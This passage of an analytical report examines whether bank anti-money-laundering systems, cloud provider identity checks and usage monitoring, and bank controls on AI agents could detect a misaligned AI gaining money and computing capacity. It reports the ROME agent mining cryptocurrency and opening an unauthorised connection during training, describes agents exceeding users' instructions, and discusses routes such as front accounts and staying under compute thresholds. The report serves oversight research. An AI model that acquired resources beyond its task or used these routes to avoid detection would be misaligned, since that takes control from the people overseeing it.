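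Results also vary a lot between banks. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* describes a pilot at United Overseas Bank in Singapore, in which machine learning increased true positives by 5 percent and reduced false positives by 40 percent. Both banks measured the change from their previous systems, so even a bank that doubles the amount of suspicious activity it finds may not know how much it still misses.

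### Measuring what the software misses

Banks have no list of the illicit accounts they missed. The police may tell them about some, but the rest are unlabelled in the data and look the same as innocent accounts.

A bank's software can seem better than it is because the bank doesn't know about illicit accounts that nobody has detected. Suppose the software catches 50 of 100 illicit accounts, and police investigations later uncover ten more. The bank now knows of 60 illicit accounts, ten of which its software missed, so it might calculate a miss rate of 17 percent. The true rate is 50 percent. If the bank then trains new software on its records, the remaining 40 illicit accounts will serve as examples of innocent behaviour.

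Project Hertha avoided the problem by using artificial data. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, ran the project with the Bank of England and published the results in June 2025. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* describes a simulated year of British payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight fictional banks and 308 million transactions. The researchers added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types and made about 1 percent of the accounts illicit. Because they had created the schemes, they knew which ones the detection software missed.

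The experiment compared banks with a payment system, the network that carries transfers between banks. A bank knows a lot about its own customers but cannot follow money through accounts elsewhere. The payment system could follow money across all eight banks, but it had only the time, amount and purpose of each transfer and coded identifiers for the two accounts. A third arrangement combined the two by adding the payment system's risk scores to the banks' software. The table shows the share of illicit accounts that each arrangement flagged.

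| | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of scheme in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The view across banks helped modestly. The researchers report that the combined software found 12 percent more illicit accounts overall than the banks found alone. That is about five more of every 100 illicit accounts, and the software still missed half. The improvement was larger for new types of scheme, and the payment system was most useful against complex schemes that involved many accounts at different banks.

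Each arrangement flagged 1 percent of accounts. Since about 1 percent were illicit, there were roughly as many flags as illicit accounts, so the banks' precision was also about 44 percent. This is much better than the 0.5 percent in the earlier example, mainly because illicit accounts were 100 times more common. If only 100 accounts in a million were illicit and the error rates stayed the same, the precision of the banks' software would fall below 1 percent.

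In the same project, when the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 95 percent of its flags were correct, but a list that short could include only a small share of the illicit accounts. With a looser threshold, the system found 51 percent of the illicit accounts, but 73 percent of its flags were false.

The comparison most relevant to AI may be between software trained on labelled crimes and software that only looked for anomalies. With the payment system's data, the trained software found 39 percent of illicit accounts and the anomaly detector found 6 percent. Between 92 and 95 percent of the anomaly detector's flags were false, because it flagged any rare pattern. No bank has a collection of confirmed cases of a misaligned AI acquiring money, so nobody can train software on such cases directly.

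Training software on human crimes might still help it detect an AI. The trained software found 31 percent of the accounts in new types of scheme, compared with 5 percent for the anomaly detector. But the new types were also money-laundering schemes designed by the same project. An AI that stole money and moved it as human launderers do might resemble these schemes, but there is less reason to expect the software to recognise an AI that did something else.

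Hertha's figures come from a simulation and do not estimate what real banks detect. The simulation had no business accounts, and the researchers modelled the schemes on published reports and expert advice rather than finding them in bank data. They also gave the trained software correct labels. An illicit account counted as found as soon as the software flagged it, but in a real bank an analyst would still have to agree. I expect most of these conditions made detection easier than it is in practice, though real banks can also use information the simulation left out, such as sanctions lists and company ownership records.

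### TD Bank and the payments nobody screened

In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to crimes that included conspiring to launder money and to fail to maintain a lawful anti-money-laundering programme. According to the IRS's press release on the case, *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank did not automatically monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Hertha's researchers had assumed that software examines every payment a bank handles.

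TD Bank intentionally excluded some types of payment from its monitoring. The Department of Justice's case page, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, lists the main exclusions as most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries payments such as wages and household bills. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios from 2014 to 2022, even though it introduced new products. Senior executives wanted the bank's budget to stay flat from year to year while its profits and risks grew.

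The vast majority of payments in that 92 percent were presumably innocent, and employees could still report any that looked wrong to them, so the figure doesn't measure how many suspicious payments the bank missed. The gap also doesn't explain everything that went wrong. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One deposited large amounts of cash at branches and gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000, and five employees conspired with a second network.

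A Ponzi scheme, in which fraudsters pay earlier investors with later investors' money, is a clearer example of a bank missing suspicious activity because it did not screen some payments. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), TD Bank processed more than 3,000 suspicious transactions for the scheme between 2018 and 2023, worth over $300 million. Nearly half involved cheques, which the bank did not monitor. It began to file reports only after a law enforcement enquiry in 2021, and those reports covered about 1 percent of the suspicious activity. A report it filed in 2024 covered about 98 percent. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.

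FinCEN also found that TD Bank failed to act even when its tripwires, to use Bostrom's term, had worked. In 2018 it had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. From 2018 to 2021, customers whose accounts staff had already asked to close received over $5 billion while the staff waited for the bank to decide. In 2020 an internal report on the largest cash customers included a clothing company handling $8 million to $20 million in cash each quarter, and an analyst highlighted it. The senior compliance officer's only comment was to ask for the report quarterly instead of monthly. Prosecutors later charged a man associated with the company.

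TD Bank is an extreme case. It received the largest penalty ever under the Bank Secrecy Act, and its case does not show that other banks also leave 92 percent of their payments unmonitored. But the gap lasted more than six years at a large, regulated bank whose auditors and regulators had repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring. An outsider who knew only that the bank had monitoring software would have greatly overestimated its coverage.

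When FinCEN proposed new requirements for anti-money-laundering programmes in April 2026, it acknowledged that firms cannot detect and report all potentially illicit transactions, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) connects the proposal to the Treasury's aim of letting firms give lower risks less attention. This may be a sensible use of analysts' time against human crime, but it could also mean less scrutiny of an AI whose account looked small and ordinary.

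### Income that is neither stolen nor disputed

Banks and payment processors use transaction monitoring mainly to detect the proceeds of crime, and fraud scoring to detect payments that will cause a loss. Both systems could detect an AI that stole money, because the victim might complain and the AI would then have to move criminal proceeds. They might find very little to flag if the AI earned its money by writing software for clients.

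A person might open an account in their own name and let a misaligned AI run a freelance business through it. The clients receive the work they pay for, so they have no reason to dispute the payments. The US reporting rule mentions attempts to disguise who controls money, but only money derived from illegal activities, and this income does not come from a crime. Lying to the bank about the account may itself be an offence, but the payments alone would not expose the lie.

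The business could still attract attention if its payments departed from their usual pattern. For example, the bank's software might well raise an alert if an account that had supported one freelancer began to receive as much income as 50 freelancers would earn and spent nearly all of it on computing capacity. An analyst would ask where the money came from, and the clients could truthfully confirm that they had paid for work and were satisfied with it. The analyst might then close the alert, having correctly found no sign of laundering or fraud.

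## Cloud providers: sign-up, quotas and usage monitoring

A misaligned AI that had money and wanted computing capacity would probably rent it from a cloud provider, giving the provider its own chance to notice something suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that models can already rent computing capacity in a simplified setting. A cloud provider has less reason than a bank to check who its customers are, but it can see how heavily they use its machines and can shut those machines down.

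### From sign-up to a large order

In 2021 the US government asked how cloud providers identify their customers. Respondents said that providers collect no uniform set of information but normally require an email address and a payment method, according to the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The document proposed making identity checks compulsory for foreign customers.

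The payment method partly serves as an identity check. The provider can ask the card's issuer whether the card is valid, and the issuer has usually identified the cardholder. Fraud scoring may stop a stolen card. But the provider mainly wants to know whether it will be paid, and a genuine card belonging to someone who agreed to help the AI would give it that assurance.

Providers also limit what a new customer can rent. A *quota* is a ceiling on how much of a service an account may use at once. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all set quotas on their clouds, and a new customer who wants many AI chips usually has to request a higher one. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour and the provider sends its bill after a month of 720 hours. A new customer with a quota of four chips can leave the provider with an unpaid bill of at most:

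4 × $3 × 720 = $8,640

With 400 chips, the loss could reach $864,000, so a provider has a good commercial reason to look more closely at a customer who asks for that many, even if it does not care how the customer will use them.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that AI chips are so scarce that customers have to request large numbers in advance. An order worth tens of millions of dollars usually involves negotiating with a sales team, and the provider may already check that the customer can pay. An AI placing such an order would have to sustain a business relationship or find a human to do so, though it may be able to place smaller orders without talking to anyone.

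### What the provider can see

Cloud providers charge for machines by the hour, so they measure how long each customer uses them. Customers can set billing alarms, which typically send a message when spending passes a chosen amount but do not stop the machines unless the customer has arranged that separately. These alarms help when someone has taken over a company's cloud account, because the company learns of the spending and can complain, but if a misaligned AI had opened the account, the message would go to the AI.

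Providers can also look for signs of abuse in network traffic, such as attacks on other computers or connections typical of cryptocurrency mining. Miners perform calculations that help maintain a cryptocurrency's ledger, in return for a chance of payment in that currency. Thieves have long mined on other people's cloud accounts so that they can keep the coins without paying for the computing, and security software often looks for mining specifically for this reason.

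It is much harder to tell what a customer is doing with AI chips. According to Egan and Heim, a provider knows the type of chip, the hours of use and how the chips are connected, but privacy and confidentiality terms prevent it from examining the customer's work in detail. Some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. Providers can't always tell even whether a customer is training a model or running one, though the way the chips are connected can help.

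A provider might know that a customer has kept eight chips busy for a month without knowing whether the chips were running a shop's chatbot or a misaligned AI. Constant use is not very suspicious, because customers pay by the hour and want to keep the chips busy. A sudden increase might be more noticeable, but successful businesses have those too.

### Why a provider acts

Cloud providers look for abuse mainly because it costs them money or brings complaints. A customer with a stolen card leaves an unpaid bill, and a customer who attacks other computers may lead the owners of those computers to complain or block the provider's traffic. A misaligned AI that paid on time and caused no trouble for others would give the provider neither reason to act.

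Banks have legal duties to identify their customers and report suspicions, but US cloud providers have no comparable general duty. A provider can suspend a suspicious account and do nothing more, which blocks the user but doesn't reveal who or what was using the account.

The provider's ability to suspend an account is still useful. Egan and Heim note that a provider can restrict or end a customer's access at any time, whereas an exporter cannot recall chips it has shipped. If an AI ran on the provider's machines, suspending its account would stop it much more directly than freezing its bank account. But the Department of Commerce warns that malicious hackers can quickly replace a lost account, and an AI that still had a copy of itself elsewhere might be able to do the same.

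### The attempt to create a legal duty

On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed an executive order on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. In it, he told the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring providers to verify the identity of foreign customers who obtained accounts and to keep records of their transactions.

The Commerce Department asked for comments that September and received 21. Many respondents supported record-keeping, but most worried about the cost, and some expected the rule to be ineffective because malicious hackers would know how to avoid verification. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that also called for providers to report foreign customers training large AI models that might help with cyberattacks, and to make sure that foreign resellers of their services verified customers'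 identities too.

The department published its proposed rule in January 2024, three years after Trump's order. Providers would have needed a customer identification programme similar in outline to a bank's. The Secretary could have exempted providers that followed approved practices for deterring abuse, and could have restricted accounts linked to foreign people or countries associated with hacking. According to a law firm summary published by JD Supra, American providers could have kept foreign resellers only if the resellers' identification programmes met the same standard. The proposal left one of its main terms open, since the Secretary would decide later which technical features made an AI model large enough to report, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

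The rule would have required identity checks only for foreign customers, but providers would have had to find out which customers were foreign. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected that providers would therefore have to demand documents from Americans too. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* supported the aim of tackling malicious use but asked the department to collect less information. Providers would have had to keep foreign customers' names, addresses, card numbers and cryptocurrency wallet addresses, along with the IP address and time of every visit to the account. CDT also argued that the duty to report AI training would force providers to disclose customer information without a subpoena or other legal process, which the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, prohibits.

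Those records, including the times of access, would be very useful to an investigator trying to work out who had controlled an account, but they would also describe the habits of many innocent customers. The proposal would have done little about an AI using a willing American's name, because the provider would have classified the account as domestic.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. That removed the instruction behind the training reports and reseller checks, but left in place his own 2021 order, which covered the basic identity checks. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted, based on a text collected in March 2025. The department does not appear to have finalised the rule since, so nearly six years after the 2021 order, American cloud providers still have no general legal duty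 to verify their customers' identities.

Export controls introduced a narrower duty. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. In 2009 it took the position that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. A new rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as a significant change of policy.

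Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing capacity to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or other listed countries. The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to an estimate by the news site TechCrunch cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

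Suppliers also have to consider who their customers' customers are. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the bureau expects them to obtain records of a foreign data centre's KYC checks, including whether companies from the listed countries own or control its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead.

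This should give some foreign data centres a strong reason to learn who owns their larger customers, and it may help an investigator later trace an account that an AI had used. But the rule's purpose is to keep computing capacity from Chinese companies and others like them. A data centre could comply fully by finding out where a customer's owners are based, without checking whether those owners make the customer's decisions.

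### Checks for the largest customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed a different scheme in October 2023, a few weeks before Biden's order. They wanted the US government to require KYC checks for customers who use enough computing capacity to train the most advanced AI models. The checks were mainly meant to enforce export controls and to let the government learn of new AI capabilities earlier. In a footnote, Egan and Heim discuss an AI acquiring computing capacity for itself, imagining a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more machines on which to copy itself. They suggest that providers make sure anyone who obtains computing capacity is a legitimate legal entity.

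The scheme counts the total number of calculations a customer's chips perform. A provider can estimate this from information it already uses for billing:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × seconds of use

Egan and Heim proposed setting the first threshold at about the amount of compute used to train leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, and reviewing it regularly. The provider would receive warnings when a customer reached, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. It would have to complete the KYC checks before the customer reached 100 percent, or else end the customer's access.

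Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations and each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. The table compares a customer who rents 1,000 chips with one who rents eight, about as many as one server usually holds.

| | 1,000 chips | 8 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per day | 8.6 × 10²² | 6.9 × 10²⁰ |
| First warning (50%) | Day 58 | Year 20 |
| Second warning (80%) | Day 93 | Year 32 |
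| Threshold | Day 116 | Year 40 |

The customer with 1,000 chips will reach the threshold about two months after the first warning, while the customer with eight chips will effectively never reach it. Egan and Heim regard this as an advantage because they expect most customers to use either far less than the threshold or far more, so the scheme would affect only a handful of companies.

The gap is a serious weakness for early warning of a misaligned AI. Many current models can run on one server, and an AI that wanted to keep a copy of itself running would not need to train a new model. Egan and Heim say they are mainly concerned with developing AI systems, and they leave the computing capacity needed to run them outside the scheme's scope. The worm in their footnote would fall below the threshold unless it obtained a very large number of machines.

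They did not want to lower the threshold to cover every AI model, because that would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They suggested combining their scheme with the 2021 executive order, so that all customers would go through a light identity check and only the largest would face detailed ones. For a small customer, the light check would matter most, but it depended on a rule that the Commerce Department does not appear to have finished.

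Above the threshold, the detailed checks would require customers to prove that their company existed, name its directors and beneficial owners, and explain in general terms what they wanted the chips for. The provider would then watch for use that did not match the explanation. Egan and Heim also list warning signs that the provider might report to the government. Two of these, unclear funding and a request for much more computing capacity than leading models typically need, could easily fit an AI's front company.

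Egan and Heim respond to the privacy concern by arguing that the provider can apply the threshold without reading anyone's code or data. This is fairly convincing for counting operations but less so for checking the customer's explanation, because a provider that knows only how long the chips ran may find it difficult to confirm what they did. Egan and Heim acknowledge that more research is needed.

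Cost is a smaller problem if the scheme covers few customers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, but banks have to check millions of people. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, and for a customer spending that much, the expense of providing incorporation papers would presumably be minor. The comparison with banks would be much less favourable if the government extended detailed checks to everyone who rents a server.

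Enforcement may be harder, because no provider knows how much a customer buys from its competitors, and antitrust law might restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest a method that would let providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Egan and Heim also hoped that the US register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would reduce the use of shell companies, but FinCEN has since exempted American companies from it. A rule may also have little effect if regulators don't enforce it. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

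### ROME and the mining alerts

Providers' monitoring has at least once detected an AI using computing capacity for something nobody had asked it to do. *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the case in about half a page. The report is about building ROME, an AI agent the team trained for coding and other multi-step tasks.

Part of the training used reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task by running commands and reading the results, software scores the attempt, and the training system adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. The attempts run in *sandboxes*, isolated environments meant to contain any damage. The team's sandbox software can also limit which outside computers each sandbox may contact.

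Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach parts of the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team held an urgent meeting. They assumed the cause was an ordinary security problem, such as badly configured network controls or an outside attacker.

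The violations then came and went during several training runs, with no clear pattern. The team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code. The researchers read the model's logs for those attempts and found that the agent had initiated the steps that produced the traffic.

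*Let It Flow* reports that the agent diverted some of the chips provided for its training to mining cryptocurrency. The agent also opened an unauthorised connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside computer. Connections of this kind can allow remote access and weaken the team's control. Neither action was requested or needed for the agent's tasks.

How convincing is the match between the alerts and the training records? It depends on how often the agent was running code anyway. If it ran code 10 percent of the time, five unrelated alerts would all coincide with it by chance about once in 100,000 cases:

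0.1⁵ = 0.00001

If it ran code 90 percent of the time, the chance would be 59 percent, and the match would mean little. Training systems often run many attempts at once, so 59 percent may be closer to the true figure unless the team could connect each alert to a particular sandbox. The paper does not give the number of alerts or attempts, so the logs are stronger evidence, since the team says it could read the commands in them.

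Outsiders cannot check those logs, because the paper does not reproduce them. It also does not say how many chips the agent diverted, how long the mining lasted, whether it earned anything or who would have received the money. Its account of the incident does not explain whether the mining program came from the agent itself or from something it had downloaded. These gaps are no reason to think the team invented the story, which reflects badly on its own product, but the case rests on one brief description by the people involved.

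The team published the paper in December 2025 and revised it in January 2026, but the passage became widely known only in March, after the head of another AI company posted about it on X. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* both report that neither Alibaba nor the team immediately responded to questions. Neither outlet describes an independent investigation or quotes anyone who disputes the account.

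In The Block's interpretation, the agent apparently decided that more computing capacity and money would help it complete its tasks. That would make ROME a close match for Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, but the paper doesn't establish this. The researchers call the actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning and present no evidence about what the agent expected to gain. Mining also took chips away from its training. The agent may have been pursuing resources, or it may have happened upon a familiar use for powerful chips without any plan for the proceeds.

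Ordinary usage monitoring, in this case a firewall, raised the alarm. Detecting this activity required no information about AI misalignment, because mining and attempts to explore an internal network are also signs of a human intruder. This supports the hope that checks designed for people can detect an AI, but only for behaviour that resembles a known kind of abuse. If the agent had used the spare chips to run another AI model, its activity would have been much less distinctive.

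The agent does not seem to have been trying to evade detection. Nothing in the paper suggests that it knew about the firewall or changed its behaviour after the first alerts, and it set off several more. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well the same monitoring would work against a capable AI that expected it.

After finding the cause, the researchers built training examples that showed the agent completing tasks safely, and Axios reports that they also tightened its restrictions. They could do this because they received the firewall's alerts as Alibaba Cloud's customer and had the training records that explained them as ROME's developer. If ROME had been running on an account rented in somebody else's name, the alerts would have gone to that account, and the provider would probably have concluded that someone had hacked its customer.

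## AI agents acting inside their users' accounts

An AI agent doesn't need to open an account if its user already has one. With *delegated access*, a verified customer lets an AI agent use the customer's own account. The customer passed the identity check, perhaps years earlier, and the bank may never have checked the agent. The agent also doesn't need someone to open an account on its behalf, because the account holder is a genuine customer who opened the account for their own use.

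How much a bank knows about an agent depends on how the agent connects to the account. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) gives the example of Muse, a personal agent unveiled by Meta in September 2026, which can connect through Plaid, a company that passes financial data from banks to apps. Customers either give Plaid their bank login details or approve the connection on the bank's own website. If they approve it with the bank, the bank knows that outside software has access and can limit it to reading the account. An agent that logs in with the customer's password is harder to detect. According to National Law Review, it looks the same as the customer to the bank's systems, has all the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record of what it did.

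### Three explanations for one payment

Suppose a woman who runs a small website lets an agent use her bank account, and the agent pays a cloud provider $200 for a server. There are at least three possible explanations:

- She asked the agent to rent the server.
- She asked it to make her website faster and to check with her before spending anything. It rented the server without checking.
- It rented the server to run something of its own that has nothing to do with her website.

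The bank would see the same login, amount and cloud provider in each case. To tell the cases apart, it would need to know what she had asked for and what the server was doing. She knows what she asked for, and the agent's developer may have a record of it. The cloud provider can see part of what the server was doing.

Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up her website, and it rents a server without checking with her. The agent has acquired resources and exceeded its instructions, but it isn't clearly pursuing a goal of its own, because it is still working on her task. An early warning would need to catch an agent that rents a server for itself. In either case, the user might notice the payment on her statement and complain, which makes the rental easier to detect than if the agent had used an account opened in an accomplice's name.

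### What banks found in October 2026

On 22 October 2026 the news site Axios reported that large American banks were detecting third-party AI agents, which the banks had not approved, inside customers' accounts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that customers had generally given the agents permission and their login details, although most banks require humans to log in to their own accounts. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Mills named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk, but did not say which banks had found what.

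In most of this activity, the agents seem to have been doing what their users asked. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said the agents were largely following instructions and were not hacking accounts or emptying them. One exception was an agent that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. It was presumably complaining on the customer's behalf, which fits an agent exceeding its instructions. No published example describes an agent clearly acting for its own ends. David Sacks, whom CBS News calls the White House AI czar, argued that sharing a password with an agent may break a bank's terms but is in no way a cyberattack.

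Reuters, citing two people, confirmed that major banks were blocking agents from customer accounts, but the claim that some agents had gone beyond their instructions came from Axios alone, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. A banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' login details, Gulf News reported. The source cautioned against automatically calling such activity unauthorised when the customer had shared the details voluntarily. Neither Reuters nor Axios established that any customer had lost money. Morgan Stanley, which had begun to block third-party agents, told Axios it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms."

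These reassurances deserve about as much weight as the alarming reports, since both rely mostly on unnamed sources. The absence of known losses is probably the strongest, because customers who lost money would have good reason to complain. The claim that banks typically spot such transactions is weaker, because an agent mistaken for its user would not be counted, and Morgan Stanley's statement has the same limitation.

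Banks may also find it easier to detect an agent than to determine whether it is authorised. One bank executive told Mills that it was difficult to tell agents apart, or to know whether a customer had authorised an agent or it had gone rogue and gained access. A bank in that position could block every agent it detected without learning which ones had exceeded their instructions.

### What each bank did

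The banks responded in different ways, and several had acted before the Axios report.

| Firm | Response to outside agents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them from acting in retail customers' accounts | Read-only access through approved data providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks those that try to log in as clients | Controlled connections that cannot move money |
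| Citigroup | Does not permit them to log in or make transactions | Limited read-only access through certain data providers |
| Bank of America | Restricts their access while it works out who is liable for their payments | Read-only access through authorised connections |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them from its platforms | No exception reported |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block, but new terms make the customer responsible | Use at the customer's own risk, which the bank can limit or end |

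Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI companies to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. This check could stop an agent from spending money without asking. It would also alert the customer, who knows what the agent was supposed to do. However, a customer who routinely approves an agent's requests might also approve an improper one.

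Schwab is the only one of the six with a published count. In mid-October its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it was blocking major agents 10 to 20 times a week, according to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*. On 28 October he told financial advisers that Schwab might see a particular agent try to log in "30, 40, 50 times" a week, according to Cohen (2026), *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*. The increase could reflect more use of agents, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. National Law Review describes the earlier figure as attempts to move money, while the later one covers attempts to log in.

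Both figures are very small for a firm that held $13.3 trillion of its clients' assets. Wurster said the number was "not many" and took it as a sign that clients had little interest in handing their finances to agents. The figures cover only attempts that Schwab recognised and stopped, and a single client's agent could account for several of them. Since Schwab stopped these attempts, it can recognise at least some agents at login, which means agents do not always look exactly like their users.

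Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November 2026, treat every transaction an agent initiates as authorised by the customer and disclaim any duty to monitor what agents do. JPMorgan's new agreement, which will apply from 1 January 2027, makes customers who give an agent access responsible for everything it does, though the bank also tries to keep such agents out. Citigroup has adopted a similar position on agents' mistakes, according to Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026).

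These terms could weaken one source of warning. Banks learn about card fraud largely because cardholders dispute payments, and a customer who expects to bear the loss has less reason to do so. A bank that treats the payment as authorised may also not record it as suspicious. But the terms give customers more reason to watch their agents and to complain to the companies that make them. Those companies can find out what an agent was doing much more easily than a bank can, and they can stop it.

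### The money at stake for the banks

Banks have a commercial reason to keep agents out as well as a security one. American current accounts pay about 0.1 percent interest on average, while some online accounts offer 3.3 to 5 percent. Many customers never move their savings, and banks rely on these cheap deposits to fund loans. National Law Review cites an estimate that agents could cost banks $47 billion a year by moving deposits to accounts that pay more.

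Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, warned in September of an "agentic bank run", in which software drains deposits in search of better rates even though nobody doubts the bank is sound. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the idea "completely overdone" (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). He pointed out that customers can already move to a better rate online quickly. But US lenders have raised the possibility with regulators (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move customers' spare cash (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*).

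A bank with sincere security concerns may also want to keep its deposits, so it might block outside agents even if they had never misbehaved. Such blocks are therefore weak evidence that agents have been acting against their users' wishes. A bank that mainly wanted to keep its deposits might also block an agent without investigating what the agent had been trying to do.

### Developments since October

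On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The framework concerns the AI systems that banks use in their own business, so it does not settle what a bank should do about a customer's agent. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework imposes no new requirements, but its considerations include keeping records good enough to reconstruct an AI's significant actions and having procedures to suspend it. Similar records for customers' agents would help a bank work out which of the three explanations for a payment was correct.

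At a Senate hearing in November, Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, declined to take a position on who should be liable if a rogue agent made an unauthorised transfer. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* also reports that the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, opposes giving agents access to accounts for now. The group mainly worries about *prompt injection*, in which a criminal hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. A hijacked agent could empty its user's account. Anyone looking for misaligned AI therefore also has to rule out prompt injection when an agent acts against its user's wishes.

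By contrast, the brokerage Robinhood has let customers connect outside agents since May, and those agents can trade shares and make card purchases without the customer approving each one. Some smaller banks are also giving agents access, according to Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*. An agent's visibility may therefore depend a good deal on where its user banks.

The UK AI Security Institute's count of finance-related interfaces had shown by July 2025 that payment tools for AI agents were already spreading before Muse appeared. Schwab plans to build its controlled connections with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data.

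### When automated behaviour becomes normal

Fraud software has long treated signs of automation as suspicious because most customers logged in by hand, while criminals used software to try large numbers of stolen passwords and card numbers. Two industry leaders warned at a banking conference in June 2026 that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

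Banks faced an early version of this problem when budgeting apps began logging in with customers' passwords. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* reports that a large bank asked Cushion, a start-up whose chatbot disputed bank fees for its users, for its IP addresses so that the bank would not flag them as suspicious. The bank could make an exception for one company it had spoken to, but this is harder when millions of customers can choose from many agents.

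An example with invented numbers shows why the signal becomes less useful. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 online sessions in a day, each lasting from login to logout. Criminals run 100 of these sessions and automate 80 of them. The bank flags every automated session. At first, 0.1 percent of the innocent sessions are automated, but the share rises to 10 percent as agents become popular.

| | 0.1% of innocent sessions automated | 10% of innocent sessions automated |
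|---|---|---|
| Illicit sessions flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Innocent sessions flagged | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 0.08% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |

The software still flags 80 of the 100 illicit sessions, but analysts would now have to review about 1,250 flagged sessions to find an illicit one, up from about 14. If they still had time for only 1,080 reviews a day and chose the flagged sessions at random, they would find on average fewer than one of the 80.

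The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a signal should change an analyst's mind. It is the share of illicit sessions that show the signal divided by the share of innocent sessions that do:

- before agents became popular: 80% ÷ 0.1% = 800
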